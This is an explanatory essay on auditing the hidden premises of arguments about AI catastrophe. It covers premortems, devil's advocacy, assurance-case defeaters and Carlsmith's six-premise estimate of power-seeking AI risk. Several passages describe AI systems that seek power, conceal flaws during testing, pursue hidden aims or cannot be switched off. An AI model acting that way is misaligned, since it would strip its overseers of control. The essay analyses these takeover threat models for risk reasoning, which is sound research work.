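- The researchers keep working on capabilities. Anthropic is moving more than 100 of them to safety projects, so an estimate that leaves this out would be too low.
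- The value of the delay lies in how far it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland doesn't claim this, and offers the figure only "from a capabilities delay perspective", but anyone who quotes it as a verdict on the plan needs the claim.

The third assumption is load-bearing for that verdict, and it looks weak. Amodei's main stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment work. Six weeks of that work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than otherwise. It could also achieve very little if the problems take years to solve, as Lifland believes. A person who quotes the figure could hedge by claiming only that the delay does little to slow capabilities.

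The first assumption is the most vulnerable. Its signpost is the same as for Amodei's assumption 6, but with the opposite implications. If Anthropic's progress slows sharply during the delay, the model has underestimated what pretraining contributes. If progress hardly changes, the model looks right and Amodei's plan looks weaker. Progress during the delay can be compared with an estimate by the nonprofit METR, reported by ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. However, six weeks is a short period for such a measurement, and the effects of a missing model might appear later. The forecasters could hedge by publishing a second estimate in which research runs at, for example, half speed, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the assumption.

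### Evidence that the method works

Nobody has shown experimentally that assumption-based planning produces better plans. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are difficult to measure and offers case histories instead. In late 2000 the RAND team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback, then agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, so it was only partly prepared, but not entirely surprised. In 1987 the team noticed that a proposed Army doctrine assumed a lasting American lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to address this, although the lead did last. Dewar says that a typical application finds one or two such implicit assumptions.

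These cases make it plausible that the techniques find things planners have missed. But they come from the method's inventors, and they don't show how often the techniques miss something or whether an ordinary meeting would have done as well. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that following a single plan over time could prove nothing unless a competing plan ran in parallel, and they proposed judging a method by whether planners find it useful. They called theirs a success by that standard, but planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't improve their plans.

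### The Key Assumptions Check and other intelligence techniques

Intelligence analysts use a related technique, the Key Assumptions Check, on judgements instead of plans. The US government manual *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes how analysts write down their current conclusion and list the premises it needs, stated or not. They ask why each premise must be true and under what conditions it might fail, then keep only those the conclusion can't do without. The manual's example is the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. People assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the police arrested two Black men with a blue car. Because the check has no shaping or hedging actions, an analyst can apply it unchanged to an argument about AI.

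The check is one of the structured analytic techniques that American intelligence agencies adopted widely after their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate these techniques. In its pilot study, intelligence publications that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than those that didn't. That is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about unexamined premises, but the comparison wasn't randomised, it covered a mixture of techniques, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make an analysis more accurate.

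Most of the controlled experiments concern a related technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst using it lists several explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), found that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

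None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check or assumption-based planning. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses uses evidence to compare explanations that somebody has already written down, so its poor results are only weak evidence about methods for finding unwritten premises. They are still a reason not to trust a technique merely because it seems sensible and professionals use it.

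Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those left to their own methods. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), accuracy also improved with adjusting and averaging, but not with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses or a step-by-step application of Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

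## Premise audits by critics and red teams

People who check their own argument can list only the premises that occur to them. In a premise audit, other people look for and attack the premises the argument depends on, stated or not. The auditors may be colleagues, outside reviewers, safety engineers or a red team, a group that tries to defeat a plan or argument as an opponent would. Researchers have tested several ways of organising such criticism, but their experiments mostly measure confidence, ideas or decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about finding implicit premises.

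### The premortem

In a premortem, a team pretends that its project has already failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the usual procedure. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. *The Pre‐Mortem* (Klein, 2003) allows about an hour.

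In one session, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the project's software would take hours to run on some of the laptops military planners used in the field. The plan had rested on the implicit premise that the software would run quickly. It turned out that the developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

To run a premortem on an argument, critics imagine that its conclusion has proved false. For the running example, the leader might announce that it is 2045, AI systems are far more capable than people, and people still control them. One critic might explain that governments let the systems give advice but never let them act. In this story the stated premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the argument needs a further premise that rules out the story or at least makes it unlikely, which is roughly that people will let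 the systems act on their own.

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people in the study who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. Klein writes that imagining that an outcome had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but Collins says the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may all have been useless.

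Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a historical plan to add a proximity fuse, which explodes near its target, to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. Expert judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the serious risks that the original planners had missed. Those risks are close to what an auditor looks for, though the experiment had only about 20 teams and one scenario.

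Other studies have measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five methods. Collins reports that imagining failure, as in a premortem, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task (d = 0.81).

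Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident already. A premortem would probably lower confidence in whichever conclusion a group chose to examine. Even if the arguments for and against AI catastrophe were equally good, a group that examined only one might come away reassured or alarmed, depending on which it chose. Auditors should therefore examine both arguments, or ignore the change in confidence and keep only the list of reasons.

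Premortems can also produce unhelpful reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results. A critic of an argument could make the same mistake by explaining a false conclusion with "something unexpected happened". Requiring each critic to name the claim that turned out false might prevent this.

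### Considering the opposite

A person can do something similar alone by asking what would be true if their current belief were wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were prompted to consider the opposite, either by direct instructions or by materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair.

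This fits the puzzle experiments by Delin and colleagues, in which a general warning about false assumptions did not help. Someone who wants to be fair about AI risk may not know where to begin, but they can answer the question "What would I expect to see over the next five years if AI systems were easy to control?"

The technique can also reduce anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by such a number after listing arguments against it. Someone who has just read an estimate of the risk of catastrophe could therefore list reasons why 50% might be too high, or 1% too low, before making their own estimate.

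### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate has the job of arguing against a conclusion, whether or not they reject it. A group's leader chooses the advocate and explains what the group thinks and why. The advocate then raises objections, and the group answers them or changes its mind. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the practice to 1587, when the Catholic Church began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

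Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a rival proposal, better for group performance than relying on experts without any conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two techniques in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. The study is unusually relevant to premise audits because the researchers judged the quality of the groups' assumptions, but the comparison doesn't show how groups with no critic would have done.

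Nemeth doubts that assigned criticism can replace real disagreement. In Nemeth's first experiment, participants who initially favoured low compensation for a personal injury discussed the case by computer with other group members, whose messages were preprogrammed. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, but participants who faced a sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position.

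Participants may have discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know what that person really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this explanation in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The accomplice was a sincere dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, with a personal view that was unknown in one, contrary to the objections in another and in line with them in the third. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any other condition. Even an advocate who openly believed the objections was less effective, because the experimenter had assigned the role.

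These results are compatible with the older research, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The gap may be wider outside the laboratory, where assigned critics have to write their own objections. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a paper on AI critics for designers, cites research in which people struggled to argue for views they didn't hold and produced superficial objections. Nemeth suspects that red teams have the same weakness because their members are also playing a role, but neither experiment included a red team.

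A language model can play devil's advocate too. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had information the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In two-thirds of the groups, a model that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups and in 32.6% of the groups without a model.

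The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because the model always had all three techniques available. Part of the improvement may also reflect greater agreement, since a group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with a model were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. The task does resemble an audit in one respect. If only one reviewer knows that a premise is doubtful, the others find out only if that reviewer mentions it.

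### Outside reviewers

An author or sponsor can also commission outside reviewers, who receive the argument and a specific question and return written objections. The author then replies to each objection. The question matters because a reviewer asked only for general comments may spend the whole review on evidence for the stated premises. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave their own probabilities for its premises, but a low probability for a stated premise doesn't reveal an unstated one. Asking "What else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow?" is a better way to find unstated premises.

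An outside reviewer can be a sincere dissenter. The Catholic Church abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of hers, to argue against her. Hitchens complained, among other things, that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church decided that this was irrelevant. The complaint depended on the implicit premise that seeking converts counts against being a saint, which the Church could hardly accept. Critics have implicit premises too, and a written reply can make them explicit.

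The exchange about an unexplained arrow on Cottier and Shah's diagram was a small, informal audit of an AI risk argument. The reader's question was effective because it addressed a single inference. The reply, that AI systems competing with people are to some extent working against them, also gave readers a new claim to examine. They could ask, for instance, whether it holds for AI systems that compete on behalf of human owners.

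### Defeaters in an assurance case

Safety engineers organise this kind of criticism around an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case divides a main safety claim into narrower claims and supports those with evidence. A defeater is a possible doubt about any part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. The examples below concern a developer who argues that operators will be able to switch off an AI system because they did so in every test.

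| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | A customer has already tried to switch the system off and failed. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test records leave out some failed attempts. |
| Undercutting | The inference | The tests used one computer, but customers will run copies on thousands. |

Undercutting defeaters are the most useful for finding implicit premises. The one in the table could be true even if every test succeeded and the records were perfect. It shows that the developer assumed switching off thousands of copies is no harder than switching off one.

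*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which the safety team and its reviewers first list all the defeaters they can find. They then build an argument to establish whether each one is true. They can set aside any defeater they refute, but if they sustain one, the developer has to change the safety argument or the AI system. The case remains incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted and recorded it as a residual doubt. Because AI developers work under time pressure, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first.

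Nobody can be sure that a list of defeaters is complete. A team can also make a weak case look strong by listing feeble objections and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses these "confidence-inflating" defeaters by having the team fill in a card for each defeater. The card records why the team raised or later dismissed the defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement and how serious the problem would be. If an assumption no longer holds, reviewers can reopen the question. In the example, a team might dismiss the worry about thousands of copies because the company plans to sell to only one customer. If a second customer appears, reviewers can use the card to find the judgement they need to reconsider.

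### When critics share the author's premises

The main objection to premise audits is that critics may share the author's assumptions. AI safety researchers reviewing each other's work could all assume that a capable system will resist being switched off, and sceptical economists doing the same could all assume that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Either group could argue sincerely and vigorously without mentioning the premise that an outsider would question first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias among the doubts that engineers should consider about a safety case, but a team that shares a bias may not notice it.

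Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the same events repeatedly, then looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict these cruxes in advance. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. For one basketball game, a model predicted that free-throw performance would be a crux, but the forecasts differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

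Comparing independent answers was much more informative, but it required several answers. On the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the cruxes found by comparing all nine, and seven revealed 83%. If the same is true of people, an audit should compare several critics' independent work instead of asking one person to predict where the others will disagree. But this method can't reveal a premise that every forecast shares, because only a disagreement counts as a crux. Nine critics from the same research group would also miss any premise they all share.

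One reply is to choose critics with different backgrounds. Dewar found that newcomers to a plan often noticed an assumption that its authors had missed, and Nemeth argues that sincere dissent makes people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong. So even an outsider's mistaken objection might lead an author to a real gap. But outsiders can spend much of their time on questions that specialists settled long ago, and an author who has answered the same beginner's objection many times may stop listening.

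Another reply is that some methods depend less on a critic's background. A critic who agrees with every word of the running example can still see that "lose control" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise. Lord and colleagues also found that people could reduce their own bias when they had a specific task. These methods help critics find the gap, but critics still have to think of what might fill it, and a background shared with the author may limit what occurs to them. None of the experiments above compared critics who shared an author's background with critics who didn't, so they don't show how much a mixed panel would help.

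### A short audit protocol

The evidence supports parts of the following protocol, but nobody has tested the whole.

1. **State the argument.** The author writes it as numbered sentences, with a date by which the conclusion should be true. *Untested as part of an audit.*
2. **Choose the critics.** At least two should sincerely reject the conclusion, and at least one should come from another field. *Experiments support using sincere dissenters. The effect of including another field is untested.*
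3. **Imagine that the conclusion proved false.** Working alone, each critic writes several stories in which the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false. *Experiments support this for finding risks in plans. It is untested on arguments.*
4. **Name the missing premise.** For each story, the critic writes down the claim that the argument would need to rule it out. "Something unexpected happened" is not an acceptable answer. *Untested.*
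5. **Compare the lists.** An organiser compares the critics' answers in pairs and adds critics until new ones contribute little. *Tested only on language models' forecasts.*
6. **Reply in writing.** The author refutes each objection, changes the argument or accepts the doubt, and records why. *Common practice in safety engineering, but untested as a way of improving arguments about AI.*

The protocol works equally well on a reassuring argument, such as "People build AI systems, so people will be able to control them." A critic might imagine that a company builds a system and sells it to thousands of hospitals, banks and power stations. Ten years later it develops a dangerous fault, but nobody dares to switch it off because too much depends on it. The stated premise is still true, since people built the system, so the argument needs the further premise that people will be able to do without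 the systems they build. The author might reply that regulators will require every hospital and power station to keep a working substitute, in which case the next version of the argument should include the premise that regulators will do this.

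## Breaking a risk estimate into conditional probabilities

Decomposition means estimating the probability of an outcome by estimating the probability of each step that leads to it and combining the results. This makes premises explicit, because the analyst must state each step before assigning it a probability. It also turns the premises into a number that people can compare and dispute. That number depends partly on how the analyst divides up the argument, so two careful people can get very different results from the same evidence.

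### The chain rule

When an outcome requires several things to happen, the chain rule gives its probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditional probability "P(B given A)" is the probability that B is true supposing that A is. Suppose someone deals three cards from a shuffled pack. The chance that all three are hearts is 13/52 × 12/51 × 11/50, or about 1.3%. The second and third fractions are smaller because each heart dealt leaves fewer in the pack. Using 13/52 all three times would give 1.6%, which is too high.

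The chain rule is a theorem, but people dispute whether anyone can supply good conditional probabilities for a step such as "the AI systems seek power", and whether a catastrophe requires every step on the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule to estimate the chance that misaligned AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table paraphrases the six premises. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

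| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
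| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's doubt about premise 2 is mainly that collections of specialised programs might do most tasks, so that few people would need systems that plan. He gives premise 3 only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should expose many problems, and a system would need particular incentives to hide them. He gives premise 4 a higher probability because, by that stage, people can easily build attractive but misaligned systems, and some developers will be less careful than others. His estimate for premise 5 reflects the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the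 defeat of all humanity, as well as the chance that people might respond effectively to the first disaster.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this contains no new numbers for the six premises, but small increases would be enough to produce the change. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and leaving the sixth unchanged gives 10.4%.

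### Changing one premise

The total is proportional to each of the six numbers, so it is easy to calculate how a disagreement about one of them changes the total. Someone who thinks that people will almost certainly be able to build such systems by 2070 might raise premise 1 from 65% to 95%, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would double the total to 10.3%. Raising premise 6 to 100% would add only about a quarter of a percentage point.

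This arithmetic holds the other five numbers fixed, which may not be reasonable. Someone might double the probability of premise 3 after learning that training leaves systems with hidden aims much more often than Carlsmith expected. Hidden aims would also make a trillion-dollar failure more likely and recovery from it harder. If they also raise premise 4 to 80% and premise 5 to 60%, the total is 19%, almost twice what changing premise 3 alone would give.

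Carlsmith assigned low and high probabilities to all six premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. Quoting "5%" without these ranges makes the result seem much firmer than Carlsmith considered it.

### What the six premises leave out

Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Someone might accidentally deploy a system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

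The estimate is a lower bound only for someone who accepts all six probabilities. A reader who assigns premise 3 a probability of 10% and accepts the other five gets 1.3%.

The list also leaves a premise implicit. Premises 3 and 4 concern systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives, but a system with faulty objectives might just do its job badly. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith argues that power helps with many different objectives, so a capable planner will tend to seek it whatever its other objectives are. Writers on AI risk call this claim instrumental convergence. In Ennis's terms, it is a backup for premise 4. Because it isn't on the list, it has no probability of its own. Two readers could appear to agree because both put premise 4 at 30%, even if one did so out of doubt about instrumental convergence and the other out of trust in regulators.

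### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, named the "multiple-stage fallacy", a way of making almost any event look improbable. A person lists stages that must happen first, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number.

The example was an August 2015 prediction by the statistician Nate Silver. He listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. On Silver's numbers the chance of getting through the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

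Yudkowsky identifies three errors that usually contribute:

- People don't update enough on the earlier stages. Silver's 50% for the last stage should have been the probability for a world in which Trump had already won five times, and in that world Trump is evidently a strong candidate.
- People treat stages as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total whatever the stages are.

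The third error becomes large when there are many steps. The table shows the total for arguments of different lengths when every step gets the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A person with good reason to assign 99% to each of ten steps should be about 90% confident in the conclusion. If they assign only 90% to each step because higher numbers sound arrogant, their confidence in the conclusion falls to about 35%.

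Using 99% more freely is a risky remedy, because people who feel nearly certain are often wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Someone this overconfident at each of ten steps would put the combined probability at about 90% when the correct figure was about 4%. Choosing between 90% and 99% for a step requires evidence about that step, and such evidence is often scarce for AI.

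Some people dispute that reasoning in stages is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's post singled out Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that the calculation did use conditional probabilities and left out alternative routes because none seemed nearly as likely as the main one. Kaufman also asked for more examples of how the method performs before anyone condemned it. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Gregory Lewis wrote that better forecasters often use decomposition, though the longest chain Lewis had used had four steps. Lewis suggested that it works for geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. This is one forecaster's experience, but it shows that lowering an estimate can make it more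 accurate.

### Did the six steps make Carlsmith's estimate too low?

Nate Soares of MIRI applies the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares argues that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near an overall probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

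Carlsmith anticipated this problem and added a version with three premises: people will be able to build the systems (65%), safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones will disempower humanity (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as the six-premise estimate. If using more premises were lowering the estimate, the three-premise version should have given a higher one. But Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent and had spent months thinking in terms of six premises, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't affect the result.

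Soares's own numbers provide another small test. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For all six, Soares quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered the estimate by eight percentage points, even though Soares was watching for the effect. This distortion is real but far too small to explain the difference between 77% and 5%, which Soares also thought reflected substantial disagreement about AI.

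Carlsmith's main defence is that using fewer premises can hide conjunctions. Someone could present "You will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you" as a single premise, but several unlikely things would still have to happen. Similarly, someone who estimates the chance of AI catastrophe directly has to judge when the systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align and how well people will respond, but may not notice that these are separate questions. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to divide an argument into as many parts as it really has. If some underlying fact makes several steps likely together, that fact should become a premise.

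Premise 4 shows how hard it is to judge how many premises an argument should have. It seems to contain two steps, since somebody has to deploy a misaligned system and the system then has to seek power on a large scale. Giving each step 80% would make the premise 64% likely, close to Carlsmith's 65%. But a cautious person might give each step 65%, which would make the premise 42% likely and lower the overall total from 5.1% to 3.3%, even though that person had learned nothing new about AI.

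### Survival also has steps

Carlsmith tried to counter another possible bias by rewording the premises as claims that catastrophe will not happen. A reader who thinks scepticism is a virtue, and so gives low probabilities to any claim, would then be sceptical about safety. Soares objects that the reworded argument still makes survival look easy, because survival requires only one of the original premises to be false, so middling probabilities still favour it.

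Soares therefore offers an argument in which survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on several conditions. To survive to 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but uses them to show that someone can choose moderate-sounding probabilities at every step and conclude that catastrophe is either unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome they divide into steps.

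Carlsmith replies that the argument depends on the uncertain claim that humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if it has all three and has a 30% chance otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 22.5% plus 30% of the remaining 77.5%, or about 46%. Multiplying the probabilities implicitly assumed that all three were necessary, which roughly halved the estimate in this example.

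Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives a more extreme example. Suppose someone estimates the chance that humanity survives artificial superintelligence over the next hundred years by estimating the chance of surviving each year in turn. They know little about 2093 in particular and don't want to sound too sure, so they give it a 99% chance of survival, which sounds safe. If they do the same for every year, multiplying the estimates gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

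### Steps that depend on the same thing

Premises about AI often depend on the same underlying facts. The following example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all three happen is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Before anyone knows whether control is hard or easy, each step has a 50% chance, but multiplying those three probabilities wrongly gives 12.5%.

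The chain rule gives the same answer if the person using it updates properly. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, AI control is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The product is again 36.5%. Someone who considers each step separately will find 82% and 89% surprisingly high, because neither step seemed more than 50% likely at the start.

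Harms argues that a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made this kind of mistake when reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI extinction. The reviewer named five ways to avoid catastrophe:

1. Nobody builds artificial superintelligence (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes it safe (70%).
3. If not, better alignment methods do (70%).
4. If not, a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%).
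5. If not, it turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

The reviewer knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each probability was conditional on the earlier failures. Harms answers that saying this doesn't guarantee that the reviewer actually conditioned them. The third number is a good one to check. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer expected, so better methods are less likely to work. Lowering that chance from 70% to 40% doubles the risk to 5.2%. The reviewer could reply that they had already allowed for this when choosing 70%, and readers couldn't tell from the calculation whether they had. To settle this, the reviewer would have to say how likely better methods would have been to work if ordinary training had nearly succeeded.

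Two steps may be expected to occur together because of a fact about the world, such as AI being hard to control in general, or because the first step occurring would change which forecasters to trust. Carlsmith tells Soares that the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how competently society responds. But if the first few stages of a pessimist's forecast came true, Carlsmith would have a reason to trust that pessimist about the rest.

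### Alternative routes

When several routes lead to the same outcome, its total probability is the sum of their probabilities if the routes exclude one another. If the routes are independent, the total is 1 minus the chance that none of them happens. Three independent routes with chances of 5%, 4% and 3% give a total of 11.5%, slightly less than the sum of 12% because more than one could happen.

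Alternative routes can also exist within a single step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that AI systems able to do science and engineering can quickly outperform people. It lists several possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and treats any one of them as enough. Showing that AI systems won't have one of these advantages therefore barely weakens the claim, but showing that no amount of speed or mathematical ability would be enough, perhaps because experiments take time, weakens several routes at once.

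Soares (2022) argues more broadly in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible futures end in ruin, and that avoiding it requires several things to go right. Humanity needs a way to deploy advanced AI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that function well enough to use both. Failure at any of these can lead to disaster. Soares puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people alive today at over 90%.

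Soares recognises that this looks like the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and accepts that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the three separate chances. Soares thinks that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity turns out to be much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. Much of the estimate therefore depends on one judgement about human competence, and someone who disagrees with that judgement has little reason to go through the problems one by one.

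Adding routes can mislead people just as multiplying steps can. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Lewis pointed out that a person might list several paths to an outcome, find none of them too improbable, and wrongly conclude that the outcome is very likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 1%, so the probability of at least one is 9.6%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 10% for any route, and so assigns 10% to each, will get 65%. And if all ten routes depend on one condition, such as AI systems having long-term goals, the total can't exceed the probability of that condition.

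The missing routes may not matter very much for Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith doubted that more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI comes from scenarios in which one of the six premises is false. If that is right, including those scenarios would raise the estimate from 5% to at most 10%.

### Uncertainty about the inputs

A single number for each premise hides how unsure people are about it. In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Froolow replaced the single numbers in Carlsmith's model with ranges of opinion and ran the calculation many times. Most of the simulated worlds had a lower risk than the average because a minority of very dangerous worlds pulled the average up.

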